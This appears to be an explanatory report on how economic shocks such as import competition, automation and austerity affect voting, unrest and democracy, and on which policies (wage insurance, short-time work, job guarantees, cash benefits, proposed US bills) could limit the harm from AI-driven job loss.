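These outcomes can occur separately. Voters can elect a radical party and remove it at the next election, and a small group can overthrow a democracy while most of the unemployed take no part. Economists have measured the effects of economic shocks on voting in considerable detail. The evidence on riots and democratic breakdown comes mostly from a few historical episodes, so conclusions about them are much less certain.

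### Import competition and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied how the China shock affected American politics. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports much as the earlier employment studies did. The table compares a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th, from 2002 to 2010 unless otherwise noted.

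| | Difference in the more exposed district |
|---|---|
| Turnout | +2.6 points |
| Republican share of the two-party vote | −0.5 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Chance of electing a Republican | +11.8 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican, 2002–2016 | +13 points |
| Donations from left-leaning donors | +35% |
| Donations from right-leaning donors | +23% |
| Fox News share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |

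Republicans won more seats without winning more votes, apparently because they gained votes in close districts and lost them in safe ones. For example, if a party goes from 49 to 51 percent in one district and from 65 to 62 percent in another, its average share falls by half a point, but it wins an extra seat.

The same shock made counties with a white majority more likely to elect conservative Republicans and other counties more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost the most in both groups of counties. Donations from moderates did not clearly change.

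Many of these estimates are only just statistically significant, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Exposure had no visible effect on which party won a district until 2010, when the fastest growth in Chinese imports was almost over. That year, the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, brought many new Republicans into Congress. The political effects of job loss may therefore take years to appear, perhaps because they depend on a movement that can attract discontented voters. The Great Recession could also have made voters in exposed places less patient by then.

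### Imports, robots and benefit cuts in Europe

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) covers 76 national elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. It compares regions of the same country in the same election, so an unpopular prime minister or a national scandal could not explain the results. Like the American studies, it uses an instrument, in this case Chinese exports to the United States.

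The difference between a region at the 25th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports and one at the 75th was about €50 of additional imports per worker over two years. That difference raised the radical-right vote share by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5 percent. Service and government workers reacted about as strongly as everyone else, although Chinese factories were not competing for their jobs, so they seem to have been responding to what was happening around them. Hays, Lim and Spoon similarly point to research in which people hurt by globalization were no more likely than others to support right-wing populism, but people in exposed regions were.

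Automation seems to have had a similar effect. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, scored Western European voters' vulnerability using the jobs that people like them used to hold in their region, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly their country was adopting robots. According to Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of vulnerability were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, which again averaged around 5 percent support, than people at the 25th. They were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

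The score measures vulnerability, not whether a person actually lost a job. It also depends partly on personal characteristics that may affect voting in other ways, so the result is only as good as the study's method of separating these influences. The effect did persist when Anelli and colleagues controlled for nativism, traditional values and fear of losing social status. (It should not be compared directly with the 0.7 points for imports, which is a difference between regions.)

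Government policy can also turn economic hardship into political anger. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer studied the British welfare cuts that began in 2010, which cost an estimated £177 a year per working-age adult in the City of London and £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, the two ends of the range. Fetzer compared how voting changed in places and households that lost different amounts, and estimated that the cuts raised the vote for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points. In the 2016 referendum, 52 percent voted to leave. Fetzer calculated that without the cuts, that share could easily have been at least 6 points lower, enough to reverse the result.

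That last step is a rough calculation based on how closely support for the party matched support for leaving. The study also looked at people who lost benefits, many of whom had not recently lost a job. But it suggests that how a government treats people after an economic shock can matter as much politically as the shock itself. People whose benefits were cut became more likely to say that public officials did not care about them.

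Economic insecurity can also make people stop voting. Supply Side Liberal's *There Is a Cultural Channel Causing People to Vote for Populism* (2017) quotes a study by Luigi Guiso and three colleagues in which people who became economically insecure were 21 percentage points less likely to vote. Those who did vote were somewhat more likely to choose a populist party, one that claims to represent ordinary people against a corrupt elite. This seems to contradict the American finding that turnout rose in exposed districts, but both could be true if the most insecure people stayed home while more intense campaigns got their neighbors to vote.

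Abstention by mainstream voters can raise a radical party's vote share even if the party gains no supporters. If 80 of 100 voters choose mainstream parties and 20 choose a radical one, the radical party's share is 20 percent. If 20 of the mainstream voters then stay home, it rises to 25 percent.

### How much of populism do economic shocks explain?

Margalit (2019) argues in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* that economists have exaggerated the importance of these effects. He does not dispute that economic shocks have decided elections, and in *Economic causes of populism* he cites a simulation in which the Democrats would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much. But a factor that moves a few percent of the vote can decide a close election without explaining why nearly half the country supported the winner.

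Margalit's later essay, Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism*, estimates that Chinese imports added about 4 percentage points to the Leave vote in the Brexit referendum. That was enough for Leave to win, but 48 percent would still have voted for it without the imports. The essay also cites a study of 25 countries in which economic insecurity accounted for only about 7.4 percent of the populist vote, even including indirect effects. In ten European countries, economically insecure people typically made up 15 to 35 percent of the supporters of right-wing populist parties, depending on the country and on how Margalit and colleagues defined insecurity.

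Margalit thinks culture matters more than economic insecurity. Populist voters differed from others mainly in feeling that immigration was eroding their culture or that city people looked down on rural areas. Research on attitudes to immigration also finds that people worry more about cultural change than about their own jobs and wages.

The sizes of the estimated effects support the point about close elections. The figures on who supports populist parties are weaker evidence that the economy plays a limited role, because shocks can also affect people who are not insecure themselves. Colantone and Stanig found that workers in sheltered jobs react too. A retired teacher in a declining factory town would not count as economically insecure, but may still vote differently because of the decline.

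Economic shocks may also affect politics by intensifying cultural conflict. Autor and colleagues describe theories in which people who lose out economically identify more with their ethnic group or nation and less with their class, which gives politicians more to gain from divisive issues. This would explain why the same imports helped conservatives in mostly white counties and liberals elsewhere. But Margalit notes that causation can run the other way, because people who dislike cultural change may also become gloomier about the economy. The voting studies are fairly good evidence that economic shocks increase support for radical parties, but they do not show that those parties would be weak without the shocks.

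### Machine-breaking in the 1830s

Between the summers of 1830 and 1832, about 3,000 riots broke out in rural England, according to research quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Farm laborers burned down farmhouses and sent landlords threatening letters signed by the fictional Captain Swing. Above all, they smashed threshing machines, which separated grain from straw and took away work that many laborers depended on.

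In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) found more riots in places with more threshing machines. Farmers might have bought machines where relations with their laborers were already bad, so Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to predict where the machines would spread. Parishes with heavy soils adopted more machines and also had more riots. The method assumes that heavy soils did not cause unrest in some other way.

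The machines caused less rioting where laborers could find other work, and more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property, had already made them poorer. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that the important question is why the forest is dry, since someone will always throw a match.

This is good evidence that labor-saving technology can lead to violence, but farm laborers in 1830 could not vote and had little other way to influence the government. People in a democracy who lose work to AI have more options besides violence.

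### Apathy in Marienthal

Long unemployment can also make people politically passive. The classic case is Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930 and left most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, using interviews, diaries, library records and measurements of how fast people walked.

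The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many gave up the Social Democratic newspaper and their political activities. They did not revolt. The researchers described most families as resigned, keeping their households going but expecting little from the future.

One village cannot show how common this response is, but newer evidence is consistent with it. Guiso and colleagues found that insecure people vote less. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that exposure to robots makes people less confident that they can influence politics.

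Apathy does not necessarily protect democracy, because people who have withdrawn from politics are unlikely to defend it. The unemployed did not overthrow Austria's government, but its chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, shut down parliament in March 1933, about a year after the researchers left Marienthal.

### Extremism between the wars

The 1930s are the main reason to fear that mass unemployment could end democracy. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, by De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, compares votes for right-wing extremist parties across countries to test whether the German experience applied more widely. It found that these parties did better after hard times, and economic growth over several years mattered more than growth at the time of the election.

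Suppose one economy shrinks by 5 percent a year for three years and then grows by 2 percent in an election year, while another grows steadily until it shrinks by 2 percent in the election year. On this evidence, extremists should gain more in the first country, where output is still about 13 percent below its starting point, even though the second has the worse election year.

The effect was largest in countries that had become democracies recently, had lost the First World War, or had electoral systems that let small parties into parliament easily. In a VoxEU column, the same researchers add that the danger was greater where right-wing extremist parties already existed, and greatest where governments allowed a depression to continue.

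The study measures votes and economic growth, so it does not directly show that unemployment destroys democracies. The United States and Britain both had mass unemployment in the 1930s and remained democratic. Votes for extremists make a breakdown more likely, but the outcome also depends on what other politicians, courts and armies do. Most rich countries today have been democracies for much longer than Germany had been in 1933. That should make them safer, but the 1930s offer too few cases to say by how much.

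### When the losers are professionals

Most of this evidence concerns factory workers, farm laborers and poor households. AI could instead displace many educated people in cities, who are generally more likely to vote and better able to organize, so the same number of job losses could affect more voters.

Displaced professionals would not necessarily turn to the radical right. IZA World of Labor's *Populism and the skill content of globalization* reports that right-wing populism rises with low-skill globalization but falls with high-skill globalization. This evidence is only indirect, because the paper does not follow educated people who lost their jobs. In the American study, trade exposure increased donations from the left as well as the right, so professionals' anger could also strengthen the radical left.

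Office jobs vulnerable to AI are spread fairly evenly across the United States, so AI may not transform the politics of particular towns as import competition did. A small shift in votes everywhere could still decide a national election. In cities that one party dominates, conflict over job losses might take place mainly within that party.

Unions could let displaced workers bargain instead of voting for radical parties. But research by Anelli and others on 15 Western European countries found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, as employment moved to industries with fewer union members. Few American office workers belong to a union to begin with.

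Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, thinks that frustrated elites are especially dangerous. In Turchin's theory, societies become unstable when they produce more people who expect wealth or power than there are positions for them. Some of those left out then lead movements against the existing order. The theory expresses political stress as a product:

political stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × financial weakness of the state

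If all three factors rise by half, political stress more than triples, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. AI could quickly affect the second factor, competition for elite positions. If 110,000 people compete for 100,000 positions, 10,000 miss out. Eliminating a tenth of the positions would double that number to 20,000.

In 2010 Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States over the following decade, and the protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 seem to fit. But one successful forecast is weak evidence, especially when it predicts something as broad as instability, and other theories could also explain those events. Critics object that the definition of an elite changes from one period to another, and that history offers few independent cycles to test. They also doubt that researchers can reliably turn patchy historical records into numbers. Similar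 concerns arose over Turchin's work on a different question, and in 2021 he and his co-authors retracted a paper on religion and the growth of complex societies after critics challenged how it had treated missing data.

The theory is a reason to watch what happens to unemployed lawyers and programmers, but not a reliable way to predict a crisis. Many disappointed graduates will probably take lower-paid jobs and stay out of politics.

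### Attitudes to AI

In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 64 percent of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts. Such worries may not affect how people vote, since voters also care about prices, immigration and other issues.

Experiments suggest that warnings alone have little effect on people's politics. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation threatens jobs. This convinced them that the threat was real, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and reading about automation is very different from losing a job to it.

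The US elections of November 2026 were not a test of how voters would react to mass job loss, because unemployment was only about 4 percent. Voters opposed data centers in nearly all of the local ballot measures about them. But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution, so the results are weak evidence about fear of unemployment.

A better test would compare changes in voting between people who lose AI-exposed jobs and similar people who keep theirs. Researchers should also ask those who lose their jobs whom they blame. Someone replaced by software may blame AI companies, the government, immigrants or nobody in particular, and each answer would benefit different parties.

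### Level, speed, duration and fairness

The level of unemployment poorly predicts its political effects. Nearly everyone in Marienthal was out of work, but there was no revolt. Trade exposure changed American elections without visibly raising the national unemployment rate.

Faster job loss could be more destabilizing because people have less time to find other work. However, none of these studies compares a fast shock with a slow one of the same size. The China shock unfolded over more than a decade and still had political effects.

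The importance of duration has the most direct support. De Bromhead and colleagues found that several years of poor growth mattered more than the current state of the economy. Their evidence comes from the 1920s and 1930s, but it is consistent with the American results, where political changes in trade-exposed districts lasted until at least 2016. The people who have been out of work longest may give up on politics while others around them turn to radical parties.

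Perceived unfairness probably also matters. The British cuts hit the poorest areas hardest, and people who lost benefits became more likely to think that officials did not care. But Fetzer did not separate the effect of perceived unfairness from that of having less money. If perceived unfairness does matter, AI could cause more anger than earlier automation, even with the same number of layoffs, because voters can see a few companies and their owners becoming extremely rich from it.

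## What can keep a job shock from becoming permanent?

If long spells without work do the most political damage, governments have a reason to shorten them. The economic case for acting quickly depends on whether the harm to workers also grows the longer they are out of work. Suppose someone who earns $50,000 a year loses a job 20 years before retirement, and each month out of work lowers later pay by 1 percent. Finding a job one month sooner adds about $4,200 in wages that month and another $10,000 over the rest of the career. If the layoff itself causes the whole drop in later pay, finding a job a month sooner adds only the $4,200.

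The evidence for getting displaced workers back to work quickly is mixed. Their hourly pay fell at once in Washington State, and German job seekers' general skills held up for at least a year. But people who retire early or give up looking often don't come back, and Chan and colleagues recommend swift help because the harm to health begins immediately and can be permanent. Preventing layoffs and keeping people in the labor force therefore matter more than rushing everyone into the first available job.

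*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026) argues that the case for preparing now does not depend on knowing how AI will change work. That is true of preparations such as better data and a benefit system that can pay quickly. But the choice of tools does depend on knowing this, since a retraining course is worth little if AI is about to take over the job it leads to.

### Slump or structural change?

Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 5 percent. If AI has raised the natural rate to 5 percent and the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates to bring unemployment back down, the cuts will raise inflation without a lasting gain in jobs. If the natural rate is still 4 percent and the Fed mistakenly treats it as 5, about 1.7 million people will be out of work unnecessarily. Hysteresis could then raise the natural rate to the 5 percent the Fed had assumed.

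The Fed has misjudged in both directions how low unemployment can go without raising inflation. In the 1970s it aimed for unemployment rates that turned out to be too low, which contributed to high inflation. In 2010, with unemployment above 9 percent, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued that most of it came from a mismatch between workers and jobs that monetary policy could not easily fix. In January 2012 most Fed policymakers still put the long-run unemployment rate between 5.2 and 6 percent. Unemployment later fell to 3.5 percent without a surge in inflation.

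Several officials now suspect that AI could cause a structural rise in unemployment. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), Fed governor Lisa Cook warned that unemployment could rise during a productivity boom without any increase in slack, the unused capacity that lower interest rates can put to work. Raphael Bostic, then head of the Atlanta Fed, made a similar point in a Reuters interview carried by Business Recorder. Like Barr, both doubted that rate cuts could fix this kind of unemployment.

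But strong growth does not prove that unemployment is structural. If AI lets the same workers produce 4 percent more each year and spending grows by only 2.5 percent after inflation, firms need about 1.5 percent fewer hours of work. The economy is then producing less than it could, and lower interest rates would help. Several indicators together are more informative than any one of them:

| | Slump | Mismatch | Lasting fall in demand for human work |
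|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall in nearly all occupations | Stay high in some occupations | Fall most in exposed occupations, with few shortages elsewhere |
| Pay within occupations | Slows almost everywhere | Rises where employers can't fill jobs | Slows or falls, first in exposed occupations |
| Output | Below what the economy could produce | Held back by shortages of particular workers | Can keep growing |

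Inflation is normally the best guide to the natural rate of unemployment when other evidence conflicts, but AI has made it harder to interpret. Hourly pay was growing slowly in late 2026, which suggests that the labor market was not overheating. Yet *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that consumer price inflation had picked up in October and that many Fed officials blamed data center construction. Many also signaled support for raising interest rates. Data centers can push up the price of power and equipment even while office workers struggle to find jobs, so wage growth is probably the better guide to the natural rate for now.

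Fed chairman Kevin Warsh also warned that disappointing returns on AI investment could bring down share prices and raise unemployment. That would be an ordinary slump even though AI had caused it, and the Fed could fight it with rate cuts.

### Strong demand

Booms seem to leave lasting gains in American employment, but relying on one to repair the damage from a slump is risky. Di Francesco and Carnevale cite a study of 18 advanced economies by Òscar Jordà and colleagues, in which interest rate increases lowered output for the long term between 1900 and 2015 but cuts had no lasting effect. In the postwar years alone, cuts also raised output for up to 12 years, though by less than increases lowered it. Preventing an unnecessary slump therefore looks more reliable than trying to make up for one later. Too much stimulus can also raise inflation, and bringing inflation down caused many of the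 recessions that did lasting damage in the 1980s.

Extra government spending would create fewer jobs if AI did more of the work. If workers' share of each additional dollar fell from 60 cents to 30, the government would have to add twice as much spending to raise their total pay by the same amount. Inflation might rise sharply before spending reached that level.

### Keeping people in their jobs

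A firm with 100 employees that needs 20 percent less work can dismiss 20 of them or put everyone on a four-day week. Under short-time work, which Germany and Italy use widely, the government replaces part of the pay that workers lose when their hours are cut. Workers don't have to search for new jobs, and firms keep employees who already know the work.

*Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais, 2023) compares firms that were eligible for the Italian program during the Great Recession with similar firms that were not. The program cut hours per employee by about 40 percent and raised the number of people employed by a similar proportion. However, it attracted many of the least productive firms, which did not offer secure jobs in the long run. It also kept workers from moving to better firms.

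Short-time work suits temporary shocks. If AI has permanently taken over a fifth of a firm's work, the subsidy only postpones the layoffs. The delay could still help if workers spent their free day training, because they would look for their next job while still employed and avoid a gap in their résumés.

### Job-search help and training

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combines the results of more than 200 evaluations of programs for the unemployed. On average, participants were about 2 percentage points more likely to have a job within a year of finishing a program, 5 points in the second year and 9 points after that. Job-search help had a small effect that appeared quickly. Training had little effect at first, because people in a classroom are not looking for work, but its effect grew later.

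The programs worked better for people who had been unemployed for a long time, which weakens the argument that help must come immediately. Many newly unemployed people would soon find a job anyway, so spending money on all of them achieves less. The programs also tended to work better in recessions.

A person who gets help finding a job may simply take one that someone else would have had. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in France by randomly varying how many young graduates in each area received intensive job-search help. Participants were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but the gain soon faded and came partly from displacing other job seekers. Displacement was worst in weak labor markets and where educated people competed mainly with one another, conditions that laid-off office workers could also face.

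Some American training programs have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that screen applicants, train them for jobs in a growing industry and help them find one. The programs raised earnings by between just over 10 percent and nearly 40 percent, mainly by getting people into better-paid work. They accepted motivated low-wage workers, so a laid-off 55-year-old accountant might gain less.

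Two of the most successful training programs were Per Scholas, which trained people for IT support, and Year Up, which prepared young adults for jobs in IT and finance. AI can now do much of this work. Similar programs could still succeed if their courses were short and closely tied to current vacancies, but the old results do not show that they would.

### Retraining and wage insurance for trade losses

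The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so whether similar workers got help depended partly on who handled their case. Benjamin Hyman used these differences to estimate the program's effect in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned roughly $50,000 more in total than they would have without the program.

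Barr calls the record of helping workers through such transitions "not encouraging". Hyman's result is more hopeful, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, and it would presumably disappear sooner if AI were also changing the occupations workers moved into. The program also reached so few people that it barely offset the losses from Chinese imports, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed.

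Wage insurance pays people who accept a lower-paid job. In the trade program, workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 a year would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after becoming old enough to qualify for wage insurance. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working during the first two years. They earned about $18,000 more over four years, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The extra taxes they paid and the benefits they no longer claimed covered the program's cost.

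This is some of the best evidence for acting early. Wage insurance also has the advantage that nobody has to predict which occupations will still need people in ten years. But it helps only if employers are hiring, and two years of payments will not make up for pay that keeps falling. The trade program also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, which would rule out many office workers. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a new program for workers whom AI displaces.

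### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal, the village where researchers documented the apathy of the unemployed in the 1930s, is now part of the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident of the town who had been unemployed for about a year or more. Participants took a preparatory course, then either got a subsidized job with a private employer or worked for a new nonprofit on tasks such as gardening and renovation, at regular union wages. They could refuse without losing their benefits.

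Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the program in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*. They randomly assigned about 60 people to two groups, one of which started several months before the other, and also compared the town with similar towns. Participants had higher incomes, felt more secure, and reported more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. Their physical health did not measurably change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and total unemployment fell somewhat less.

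Card, Kluve and Weber found that public job programs did little to help people get regular work afterwards, and sometimes made it less likely. The two results are compatible, because a guaranteed job can improve people's lives while it lasts without leading to another one. A job guarantee is therefore a weak cure for hysteresis, but it is one of the few tools that would still work if private employers needed fewer people. Results from one small town cannot show whether a government could find useful work for millions, or keep the jobs from drawing people away from private employers.

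Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of the citizens in their workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. These jobs supported a high level of wellbeing, but citizens depended heavily on the state and came to expect more pay than private employers offered.

### Help for places

In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2019), Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues studied British investment subsidies in poor areas, using changes in European Union rules about which areas qualified. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10 percent and reduced local unemployment. All the gain came from small firms, because large companies took the money without expanding.

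This kind of aid could have helped a furniture town a lot after the China shock. It is less suited to job losses from AI because vulnerable office jobs are spread across the country, though a state capital that lost many of its clerks might benefit. If AI also meant that new factories and offices needed fewer workers, the subsidies would have to depend on how many people a firm hired, or they might mostly pay for machines.

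### Jobs or cash?

In November 2026 Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, argued that full employment should be the goal even if AI destroys many jobs. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, objects to universal basic income and to newer plans that would give every American an equal dividend or shares in AI companies. He argues that these policies neglect the dignity and social contact that come from work, and the bargaining power workers have when jobs are plentiful. He adds that they could use up the money and attention needed to create jobs, when there is plenty of useful work to do. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the jobs he would create in education, mental health, rural care and counseling.

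Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund worth about $7 trillion, which would at first pay an annual dividend of 5 percent, or roughly $1,000 per person (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). That would be a small help to a clerk who had lost a $40,000 job. The same $350 billion a year could pay for five million jobs at $70,000 each, including overheads.

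Sperling draws on the New Deal, when Franklin Roosevelt's advisers said that sending checks to the unemployed would be cheaper than running work programs. Roosevelt chose the programs because he thought people needed to keep their self-respect. Sperling cites evidence that participants in one program, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. Chan and colleagues found some support for his view of work in studies of lottery winners, the vast majority of whom keep working. They conclude that cash is valuable but far from sufficient.

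The policy writer Matt Bruenig argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) that AI needs no special remedy. Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and most of the population at any moment is too young, too old or otherwise not working. Rich countries know how to support such people through generous unemployment benefits and universal child care, education and health care. In his view, AI makes these programs more affordable by making the economy more productive.

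Cash has other advantages. A government can send it within weeks, and it leaves people free to train, care for relatives or retire. If demand for human work fell permanently, a state that offered jobs instead would have to keep creating them indefinitely, including some of little use. A universal payment also continues when someone takes a job, so it avoids the problem Ljungqvist and Sargent saw in benefits that stop.

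Experience suggests giving people cash reduces work only slightly. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's annual dividend from oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, did not lower overall employment, though it increased part-time work. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Participants were about 2 percentage points less likely to be working than a comparison group and worked a little over an hour less per week.

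Sperling's objections are more convincing against equal dividends than against Bruenig's proposals, because unemployment benefits go to the people who have lost their pay. But Bruenig says little about what happens to someone who spends years outside the labor force. If the damage comes from the transition, the case for creating jobs is stronger, since the jobs can keep people employable until private employers hire again. Governments will have to rely more on cash support if demand for human work keeps shrinking. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, and only 17 percent preferred direct income support.

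### What governments have done

Governments have so far mostly proposed new measures or adapted existing ones. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to report whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for rapid retraining and better research on AI's effects on workers. In April 2025, Singapore began paying unemployed people up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months if they look for work or train, though the program covers job loss from any cause.

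Members of the US Congress have introduced a series of bills, many to create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes several of these bills. The table shows the main approaches.

| Bill or sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | Tax AI companies to pay for jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
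| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Cover more workers and lengthen unemployment benefits in downturns |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Make the AI industry pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (Banks, Hassan, Hickenlooper and Husted) | Track AI layoffs, improve job forecasts and study rapid retraining |
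| Gottheimer and Lawler | Give firms a tax credit for 30 percent of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Take a 50 percent public stake in the largest AI companies |

The proposals in the last two rows differ widely. The tax credit would help people who still have jobs, and it covers skills such as prompt engineering that AI may soon make unnecessary. The Sanders fund would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, quotes supporters including Gina Raimondo and Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

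Two of the bills would respond to unemployment automatically, without waiting for Congress to act in a crisis. The first bill's tax would start at 2 percent of the value of AI tokens (the units of text that models process) or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raised more. Its rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would let people draw benefits for 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

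These triggers would work well in a sudden slump, but they could miss a years-long decline in employment, which AI seems more likely to cause. If displaced workers leave the labor force, the tax could stay at its lowest rates and the 52-week benefit might never begin, even as employment kept falling. A trigger that also used the prime-age employment rate would catch more of that decline.
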